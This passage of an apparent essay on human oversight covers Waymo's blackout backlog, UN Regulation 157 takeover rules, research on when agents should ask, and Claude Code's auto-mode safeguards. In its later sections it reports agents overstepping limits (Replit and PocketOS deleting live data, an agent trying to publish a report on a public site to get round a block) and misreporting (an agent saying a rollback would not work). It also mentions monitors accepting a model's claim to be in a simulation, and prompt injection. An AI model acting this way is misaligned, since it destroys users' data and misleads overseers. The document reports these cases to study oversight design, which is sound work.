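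Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a spike and formed a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

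The remote assistants who answer these requests advise the cars but do not drive them. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A few people can serve a large fleet because an adviser does not have to recover a feel for the steering and no car needs constant human attention.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). These figures date from two months after the power cut and do not show how many people were working that night. A pool of that size can handle ordinary peaks, for the same reason that two supervisors do better with a shared queue. It helps much less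 when one event causes hundreds of cars to ask for help at once, because the requests are no longer independent. Requests from a company's agents could surge in the same way if its login service failed and they all stopped to ask what to do.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo's data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Dividing the number of stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because one car may have stopped several times or somewhere other than a signal. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

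The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that Waymo apologised for the disruption and blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. Callers who knew which cars were blocking a fire engine therefore had to queue as well.

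### Too few helpers or too many questions

Phil Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. A queue that takes two hours to build can take six to clear, which supports his view. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

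Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman both call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Backup staff would be idle most of the time and easy to cut from a budget, so companies may keep them only if their permits require it.

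Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, was less sure that a shortage of people explained the jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (Smith), he speculated that the power cut had disrupted the wireless connection, or that the cars had rejected the advice they received. He had also seen companies across the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. Delays can then grow beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, and advising a blocked car would have achieved nothing until the one in front had moved.

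Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but does not show how well the company managed it. Its main remedy was to have the cars ask fewer questions. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and it later began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This follows the asking rule, which justifies fewer questions when asking is more disruptive. Whether the change also made the cars less safe depends on how often the assistants had been telling them to wait, and Waymo's account gives no figure for that. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

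Smith also asked what a car does while it waits for advice. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would classify it as Level 4. If it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. On that view, the remote assistant has taken over the part of the commuter's job that involves responding to get the car out of trouble, but for dozens of cars instead of one. A single car that stops for five minutes is mostly a nuisance, but hundreds that stop together can hold up an ambulance. So whether a case can wait, the argument's third premise, depends partly on how many others are waiting.

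Regulators have not settled how many helpers a fleet needs. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported large differences between companies in response times and in the qualifications of their remote staff, and the senator asked the national road safety regulator to investigate. Stalled Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, though that jam may have had a different cause. The mayor then called for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

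### Whether to search, ask or carry on

Unlike a car at a dark signal, an agent can often look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Hanzhao Wang, Shengjie Liu and Zhengchao Wang, October 2026), whose agents keep working after they ask, also covers several agents that share one person. Each agent's task lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records, do other work or wait, and the person, if available, answers at most one question. The best plan has the lowest expected total cost, counting delay, searches, interruptions and the person's time.

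Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. If p is the probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the probability that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

If p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the answer is in the records for 60 of every 100 tasks, and the first search finds it for 30. Of the 70 tasks left, only 30 have an answer to find, so the second search succeeds for 15, or 21% of the 70. Over six searches, the chance of success falls from 30% to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never written down.

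The more disruptive an interruption is, the longer the agent should search before asking. In one example with these probabilities, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay. It should ask after one failed search if an interruption is as bad as 3 periods of delay, and after three failed searches if it is as bad as 8. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

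In the model, an agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do, because the answer may arrive while it works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one case, adding a single unit of other work raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer. A company that judged its agents by how seldom they asked would count this increase as a fault.

Deciding whose question to answer first is harder. It would be convenient to give each question a score, based on its own urgency and on the chance of finding the answer in the records, and always answer the highest. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score gives the best choice in every case, using three tasks that have no other work left. Delay costs 4 per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A search would find the answer for A with a probability of 75%, for B with 10% and for C never. The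 total expected costs are:

| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first | Person answers C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, which is urgent, while B searches. Once C joins them, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. The person should then answer B while A searches, since A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. The best order for A and B therefore depends on whether C is waiting, so no fixed score for each could give the right order in both cases.

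The wrong order is only about 0.6% worse than the right one in the first case and 4% worse in the second. So the proof rules out a perfect ranking, but it doesn't show that a simple one would do much harm.

To get close to the best plan, the paper proposes a policy that assigns a penalty to sharing the person's attention. For each pair of tasks, the penalty is the extra loss when they share a person instead of each having its own. Suppose that two agents can do nothing but wait, that each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and that the person is available half the time. The person helps the less urgent agent second, so it waits two extra periods on average and the penalty is 2. The policy adds up these penalties to account for the delay that each question imposes on other agents, as in the case of the eleventh agent.

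Wang, Liu and Wang tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was only 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. But it saved only 1.1% compared with a policy that weighs searching against asking for each agent and ignores the queue. So in these small groups, most of the gain came from sensible choices by each agent. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, where the average saving over the policy that ignores the queue rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

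The policy also worked with real language models, in a test where four agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less than the one that ignores the queue if the person was available a quarter of the time, and the same if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely between sets.

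The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is optimistic given how often tired testers approved dangerous commands. If each extra question makes later answers a little less careful, the model's value for the person's attention is too low, and agents should search the records more and ask less than the model implies. This would not apply to permission requests, because searching the records cannot replace consent.

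The model also assumes that delay does the same harm in every period. That fits a purchase that is running late, but not a payment job that will charge customers twice at 14:15, where waiting does little harm before that time and a lot once it arrives. An agent with such a deadline may need to go ahead of others whose delay does more harm in total, and the supervisor can prioritize it only if the agent states the deadline in its message.

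## What an agent should do when nobody answers

A supervisor who is asleep, in a meeting or busy with another agent may not answer even a clear message with a deadline. The case against Level 3 assumes that nothing else keeps things safe until the person responds (premise 5). Regulators have tried to make this false for cars by requiring a Level 3 car to stop itself if its driver does not respond.

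### Regulation 157 step by step

The requirement comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

The car monitors its driver long before it needs help. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two kinds of sign in 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep should therefore get a request within about 45 seconds of the last signs of being awake. Drivers who are reading still blink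 and move, so they pass the check.

When the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to reach a standstill before that point if the driver never responds. When something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence is then as follows:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
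|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends films and other distractions on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning, which must now include one that the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lamps and begins to stop, if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lamps on and does not move again until someone drives it |

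The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop yet. When the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or are at least facing the driving task, before it hands over control. Steering firmly enough also switches the system off. Both tests can detect a driver who is still looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road without understanding it.

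After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may begin to stop immediately, without the ten-second wait. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, whether or not it has issued a takeover request.

A car that holds 60 km/h for ten seconds after asking the driver to take over travels 167 metres. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest it should normally aim to brake in this manoeuvre, it needs another 35 metres and stops about 14 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h the same sequence takes 19 seconds and 524 metres. A car travelling at that speed that has to hand over at an exit must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre before it, unless it slows down while it waits.

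Later amendments seem not to have changed this sequence. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a page in a database of vehicle regulations, lists four supplements to the text, on topics such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. A broader regulation may soon govern some of the same systems. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a further amendment under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

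### The risks of a stop in traffic

Regulation 157 requires that the car itself be able to stop behind an obstruction blocking its lane, at any speed at which the system may operate. A commuter who never looked up from the report would end up stopped behind the wreck instead of hitting it. The driver is still useful for getting the car past the wreck, but is no longer needed to prevent the collision.

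However, the commuter would be sitting in a stopped car on a motorway. The regulation calls for a stopping place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which may be the lane the car is already in. Manufacturers can get approval for speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop, so faster cars have a better chance of reaching the hard shoulder. But they still need a gap in the traffic and working sensors, and some roads have no shoulder.

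Stops are also more common than emergencies. In the invented figures used earlier, 1,000 handovers, half of them to disengaged drivers, caused 2.5 harms. Suppose that one disengaged driver in five still fails to respond, and that the car stops each time, whether or not the case is urgent. Then 100 cars stop. If one stop in 50 leads to a collision, the expected number of harms is 2, only slightly fewer than 2.5. If one in 1,000 does, it is 0.1. Automatic stops therefore need to be very safe to reduce harm much, and may not reduce it at all if they are only fairly safe.

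Regulators may not find out which of these is closer to the truth. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the text of the new automated driving rules did not define an unsafe place or require a report when a car completed its stop in one. A stop can also endanger people outside the car, as happened during Waymo's backlog in San Francisco, when stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

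So premise 5, as stated, is no longer true of approved Level 3 cars. A weaker version is still true, in which something else keeps things safer in the meantime but has its own risks.

### Six possible default actions

An agent's equivalent of the automatic stop is a safe default action, agreed in advance, that it takes when it needs a decision and nobody answers. Agreeing on it beforehand matters because an agent that asks for help has already signaled that it is poorly placed to decide alone.

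An agent that gets no answer has at least six options, and four cases show how they differ. In the first, an agent proposes to permanently delete 400 old emails. In the second, the migration agent has switched the shop to the new database, payments are failing, and the agent proposes to rewrite the payment records before a scheduled job retries the payments. In the third, a customer was charged $600 twice and needs the money back today to pay her rent, but the customer-service agent may not refund that much by itself. In the fourth, a security agent has found an intruder copying files from a server and proposes to wipe the server and rebuild it.

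| Default | Email deletion | Half-finished migration | Urgent refund | Server under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Safe | Safe until the retry job runs | Customer may miss her rent | Intruder carries on |
| Refuse the action | Safe, but someone must restart the task | Shop stays half-moved | Customer may miss her rent | Intruder carries on |
| Return to a saved state | Nothing to undo yet | Loses orders placed since the switch | Nothing to undo | May leave the intruder's way in open |
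| Continue only with unaffected work | Useful | Useful, but the job still runs | Speeds up the later decision | Useful, but not enough |
| Take a limited protective step | Unnecessary | Pause the retry job | Pay a small advance | Disconnect the server |
| Proceed as if approved | May destroy wanted emails | May corrupt the records | May pay a fraudster | Destroys evidence and perhaps data |

Waiting and refusing look the same until a late answer arrives. An agent that waits keeps its request open, so if the owner of the inbox says yes the next morning, it deletes the emails. It should check the list again first, because the list may be out of date if, for example, the owner replied to one of the old messages overnight. An agent that refuses closes the request, so the owner has to start the task again. Refusing is safer when circumstances change quickly, but otherwise waiting is more convenient.

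An agent can also make a decision while appearing only to refuse. If the customer-service agent declines to pay the refund without approval but tells the customer that her claim has failed, it has decided the question it was supposed to pass on. It should tell her that nobody has decided yet and when she can expect an answer.

Returning to a saved state works only when everything that has happened since is contained within the saved system. Before the shop switches databases, the migration agent can discard its copy and lose only time. After the switch, going back would lose the new orders. On the attacked server, restoring an old copy could remove the intruder's tools, but it could also erase the evidence of how the intruder got in and leave the same weakness open to another attack.

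An agent can continue with unaffected work while it waits for an answer, but deciding which work is unaffected is hard. Comparing old customer records is probably fine. But if the migration agent starts building reports that rely on the payment records it wants to rewrite, each hour of work makes it harder for the engineer to reject the rewrite.

In both cases where waiting increases the danger, the best default is a limited protective step. Pausing the retry job is quick and reversible. Disconnecting the server stops the copying, and investigators can still examine its memory if it stays switched on. For the refund, a company might let the agent advance $100, which might not cover the rent but would limit the loss if the claim were false.

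Protective steps also do harm when the agent is mistaken. A false alarm would take a healthy server offline, and an intruder who knew the rule could trigger the alarm on purpose to close the shop. "Protective" is also a vague word, and an agent under pressure to finish could apply it to nearly anything. A short list of permitted steps, with limits on their cost and duration, is therefore better than a general instruction to prevent harm. Somebody has to write that list before the emergency, and companies are likely to skip that work.

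No single default is right for all four cases, or even for the whole of one job. The migration agent should wait if it gets no answer before the switch, but pause the retry job if it gets no answer afterwards. It could also check that the engineer is available, as the car does with its driver. If it asks her just before the switch whether she can be reached for the next hour and gets no reply, it learns that she is away at a point when waiting does almost no harm.

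### Why silence is not consent

Treating silence as approval has long been accepted in offices. Someone circulates a draft with a note that it will go out on Friday unless anyone objects. This usually works because the recipients have probably seen the note and had time to read the draft, and mistakes can be corrected later. When an agent asks to delete something, the person may not have seen the request or had time to consider it, and the deletion may be impossible to undo.

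Silence is weak evidence that an action is harmless. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are for harmful actions, and that the supervisor is away half the time. When she is there, she objects to nine out of ten harmful actions and to no harmless ones. She therefore sees 10 of the harmful requests and objects to 9. Of the 991 requests that get no objection, 11 are harmful, so the probability that such a request is harmful is about 1.1%, down from 2%. If she is away nine times in ten, the probability falls only to about 1.8%.

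An explicit approval is much better evidence than silence. With the same supervisor, who is there for half of the requests, only 1 of the 491 actions she approves is harmful, or 0.2%. Silence can mean either that she approved the request or that she never saw it, and the agent can't tell which.

If an action is reversible, the difference between silence and consent may not matter much, since the supervisor can object when she gets back. But if the emails have been permanently deleted, a late objection can't restore them. Treating silence as consent would also let anyone who wanted a bad action to go through exploit her absence. An attacker who had planted instructions in something the agent reads would only have to make the agent send its request at three in the morning, when the supervisor is probably asleep.

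When nobody answers, an agent should take only the actions it was authorised to take beforehand. If the company has decided that its agent may disconnect a server during an attack, the agent can do so without a reply. An hour of silence does not authorise it to wipe a server if the company never has. This rule is sounder than forbidding anything irreversible without an answer, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. If an intruder copies files while the agent waits, nobody can make them secret again. Under Regulation 157, similarly, the car stops according to a rule settled at its approval, and the driver's silence never permits it to drive on indefinitely.

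### When waiting is worth its cost

Some delays are expensive enough that a company will want to put a figure on them. Suppose waiting costs $20 a minute, and the action that the agent wants to take has a 2% chance of being a mistake that costs $50,000. Acting at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. If the supervisor's answer would prevent the mistake, waiting is cheaper for up to $1,000 / $20 = 50 minutes. In general, with a probability p of a mistake, a loss L and a cost of w for each minute, waiting is worthwhile for up to

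pL / w minutes.

This limit depends on how carefully the supervisor checks. If she misses one mistake in ten, her answer prevents an expected loss of $900, and the limit drops to 45 minutes. If she misses 86.4% of mistakes, as the testers in the Claude Code trial did with dangerous commands, the limit drops to less than 7 minutes.

The limit depends just as directly on p, which the agent has to estimate:

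| Chance of a mistake | Longest wait that is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 25 minutes |
| 2% | 50 minutes |
| 5% | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Suppose an answer will come in 30 minutes, so that waiting costs $600. An agent that estimates the risk at 0.5% expects to lose $250 by acting, so it acts. If the true risk is 2%, it has accepted an expected loss of $1,000 to save $600. The models tested earlier often misjudged their own accuracy by far more than 1.5 percentage points.

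The 50-minute figure is easy to misuse as a timer. It is the longest wait worth accepting if the agent knows beforehand how long the wait will be. An agent that has already waited 50 minutes cannot get the $1,000 back by acting, and the action is as risky as it was at the start. What counts is whether the next minute is worth $20, which it is as long as

chance of an answer in the next minute × pL > $20.

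If the risk of a mistake is 2%, waiting another minute is worthwhile when the chance of getting an answer in that minute is above 2%. If the risk is 1%, the chance has to be above 4%.

The engineer is at her desk four times out of five and then replies in 2.5 minutes on average. Otherwise she takes 40 minutes on average. At first she is likely to answer soon. As the silence goes on, she is increasingly likely to be in a meeting, and the chance of an answer in the next minute falls towards one in 40, or 2.5%. That is still above 2%, so an agent that correctly puts the risk at 2% should keep waiting however long she takes. An agent that puts the risk at 1% would act after about 12 minutes. Underestimating the risk by half therefore makes the agent act when it should wait, in exactly the cases where the engineer is away.

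Giving the agent the option of a protective step makes its decision much less sensitive to its estimate of the risk. Suppose the step costs $300 in lost sales, does no other harm and stops the $20-a-minute loss. It is cheaper than waiting if the answer will take more than 15 minutes, and cheaper than the risky action if the risk of a mistake is above 0.6%. An agent would therefore choose it over the risky action whether it believed the risk was 1% or 2%. An agent that believed the risk was 0.5% would still wrongly choose the risky action, so the company has a reason to rule that action out in advance.

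The calculation assumes that every minute of waiting adds the same amount of harm. If the harm comes at a fixed time instead, as with the payment job, the agent should take its protective step while it still can.

### Microsoft's draft code

An agent also needs to accept its default when it takes effect, even if that leaves the task unfinished. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code on keeping AI under human control, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The code applies to the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft opened the draft for public consultation, so the wording may change.

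According to Revell, the draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. Controlling today's agents is a more modest goal, but it also requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

When nobody answers a request for permission, an agent should be allowed to fail the task but not to work around the request. If it cannot get permission to delete emails through the mail program, for example, it must not look for another program that deletes them without asking. An agent that is allowed to fail also has less reason to treat silence as consent.

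Failing the task is harmless for the emails. For the migration, the advice to fail the task is incomplete, because a failed migration can leave the system in several states, and in some of them the shop is losing payments. Accepting shutdown has the same problem if the order comes while an agent is moving a table. This is a reason to build the work in steps that an abrupt stop can't leave half done, or to have separate software finish or undo the current step, but it doesn't justify letting an agent resist shutdown.

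An agent also needs a way to give up, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did not have during its security exercise. A rule that a model should give up would be more effective if the software around it provided a command for doing so. A code of conduct only describes the behaviour a company wants, so Microsoft will still have to test whether its models give up when nobody replies and the goal is within reach.

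### Unanswered requests in agent products

Claude Code handles an absent user differently in its two main modes. With manual approval, a command that needs permission does not run until the user answers. This is safe for most programming work, but someone who leaves the agent a long task at 10 p.m. may find in the morning that it stopped at 10:05. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead, so a command is either refused or run without anyone having to be there. The user has consented in advance to whatever the classifier allows, including the mistakes it lets through. Claude Code can also return from auto mode to manual approval, but that helps only if the user is there to answer.

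Neither arrangement is a protective step, because the right step depends on the task. A general coding tool can't come with a rule to pause a particular shop's payment job, so the company that deploys the agent has to set that default.

An agent needs information about how the product handles unanswered requests. Two companies could both promise that their products ask before risky actions, but one product might hold a request open for days while the other cancels it after a minute. The documentation should state how long a request stays open, whether an approval still counts if the situation has changed by the time it arrives, and what the agent receives when time runs out. If the agent gets only a generic error, it may treat the missing answer as a technical fault and try again by another route. A clear message that nobody has approved the action gives it a reason to stop.

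Regulation 157 is a model for such documentation. A manufacturer must declare which types of situation will make its car ask the driver to take over, and which severe failures will make the car begin to stop without waiting ten seconds. It must then satisfy an independent technical service that the system meets the requirements. An agent developer could publish the same two lists for its agent and test them by leaving a request unanswered at each stage of a job, then checking an hour later what state the agent has left things in.

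## Designs that work without a last-minute rescue

A safe default limits the harm when nobody answers. A company can also arrange the work so that the agent rarely needs an urgent answer, by making one of the five premises false before it starts. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback systems and a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025), none of which requires the user to react faster.

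Separation limits what the agent can reach, rollback lets someone undo its actions, and a planning mode settles decisions before work starts. Automated checks on each action and review of finished work before it takes effect have the same aim. In the database migration, the five designs might work like this:

| Design | Premise it tries to make false | In the migration | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
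| Limits on reach | The system hands over cases it can't handle | The agent cannot delete old tables or touch the live shop | Someone still has to switch the shop over |
| Actions that can be undone | Those cases cannot wait | The shop writes new orders to both databases for a week | Double charges and messages to customers |
| Decisions settled before work starts | The person has disengaged | The engineer sets the failure rate at which the shop goes back | Events nobody foresaw |
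| Automated checks on each action | Nothing else keeps matters safe | Software compares the databases and vets each command | Errors the checks miss |
| Review before work takes effect | Those cases cannot wait | The engineer inspects the finished copy before the switch | Faults that appear only in live use |

Because the premises must all hold in the same case, one design may be enough for one case and useless for the next.

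### What the agent can reach and what people can undo

If an agent has no way to delete anything, it cannot botch a deletion or hand one back half-finished. Unlike a rule about when to ask for help, a limit on what the agent can do works even when the agent doesn't realise it needs help. For the migration, the engineer could give the agent a login that can only read the old database and write to the new one.

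After reading Anthropic's results for auto mode, Willison wanted to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The deletion at PocketOS supports this approach. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent's task was in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. However, the agent could still reach the live database.

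Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The shop also still has to move to the new database eventually. If the agent can't do that, the engineer has to take over, but this handover is planned, so she does the work at a time she has chosen and with the details fresh in her mind.

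Making actions reversible challenges the premise that cases cannot wait, because a person can correct mistakes later. Keeping the old tables for a month lets the shop recover from mistakes before the switch. After the switch, the shop can still go back without losing orders if it writes each new order to both databases for the first week. This takes extra engineering, and the two databases may stop matching. The shop also cannot undo anything that has left the system, such as an email to a customer or a payment that made her miss her rent.

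A backup helps only if the same mistake cannot destroy it. Suppose a backup repairs nine in ten harmful deletions, leaving 10 out of 100 unrepaired. If a third of the deletions also remove the backup, 40 are left unrepaired. PocketOS had backup copies, but the same mistake could destroy them. Supervisors also need a way to check, without relying on the agent, what they can undo. Replit's agent told the affected user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

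### Whether people judge better before work starts

An engineer can decide on Monday, while she is paying attention to the question, under what conditions the shop should return to the old database. She might rule that it goes back if more than 2% of payments fail in any five-minute period. Software can then apply the rule on Tuesday without waiting for her, even if she is ignoring the agent.

Claude Code has a plan mode for settling decisions early. The agent reads files and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the project until the user approves. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference alone doesn't establish that people judge better before work starts.

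But a plan also contains more to reject. If it makes n separate choices, and a user objects to each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97^n.

A user who rejects 3% of commands, and is no more critical of plans, would reject about 39% of plans if each contained sixteen independent choices. Real plans vary, and their choices are not independent, but the gap between 3% and 39% can arise without any improvement in judgement.

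Some of the rejections are also ordinary requests for edits. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for declining a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. People who choose to see a plan first also probably intend to read it.

The rejection rates do not show whether people reject the right plans. A version of the 1,053-tester trial with dangerous steps planted in the plans would be much more informative. There are still reasons to expect plan review to go better. Users know what they want to achieve but may not know what a particular command does. Sending back a plan also wastes little work, and even if plans are only bundles of choices, reading one page is easier than answering sixteen prompts. But a plan can leave out the command that does the damage.

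People can also approve a plan without having made the decisions in it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their justifications.

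Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result suggests a risk in plan review, because an engineer may believe she chose how to merge duplicate customers when the agent's preference decided it. Writing down the decisions that matter before she asks for a plan would be safer.

People can also decide early by setting standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in an experiment that simulated a day of an agent's actions, with participants who did not work in software. Before the day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the day's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions.

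The rules gave less protection than expected. People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, while people who approved or refused every action individually blocked 60%. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

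This is evidence against postponing decisions, not settling them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but people wrote only 16 such rules. Their reluctance makes sense, because the day's work included a necessary deletion that "never delete anything" would have blocked. An engineer who knows the job can write a narrower rule, such as a ban on deleting the old tables before the end of the month.

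### How auto mode checks each action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes having people approve each action as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Claude Code's auto mode has software do most of the checking instead. If it works, something other than the user keeps the agent's actions safe, even while the user is away.

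Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed order. It applies explicit rules first, so a command that the user or company has banned does not run. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to a classifier, which is a second AI model.

The classifier judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or, by default, tool output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. This is sensible, because monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have accepted its claim to be in a simulation. Leaving out tool output prevents the classifier from reading instructions that an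 attacker may have hidden in a web page.

By default, the classifier blocks live deployments and migrations, mass deletion from cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A user can clear most blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a general request such as "Clean up the repo" does not count as consent to any particular destructive step. The engineer would therefore have to tell the migration agent specifically to switch this shop to this database.

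Auto mode is designed never to approve sending data such as source code or passwords to an outside destination that the company does not trust. Even an explicit request from the user does not override this block, so anyone who wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own absolute bans. According to Anthropic's account of its customers, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

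When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. If the agent finds none, it can ask the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, auto mode blocked commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

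A safer method and a workaround can be hard to tell apart. If an agent is refused the use of a public site, trying another site is reasonable if the refusal covered only that site, but a violation if it covered everything outside the company. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are denying a single action or ruling out an entire approach. The same distinction would be useful in a classifier's refusals.

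In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

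Results are better in tests against deliberate attacks. In one, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that those models resisted those attacks, but it reveals little about how much the classifier contributed.

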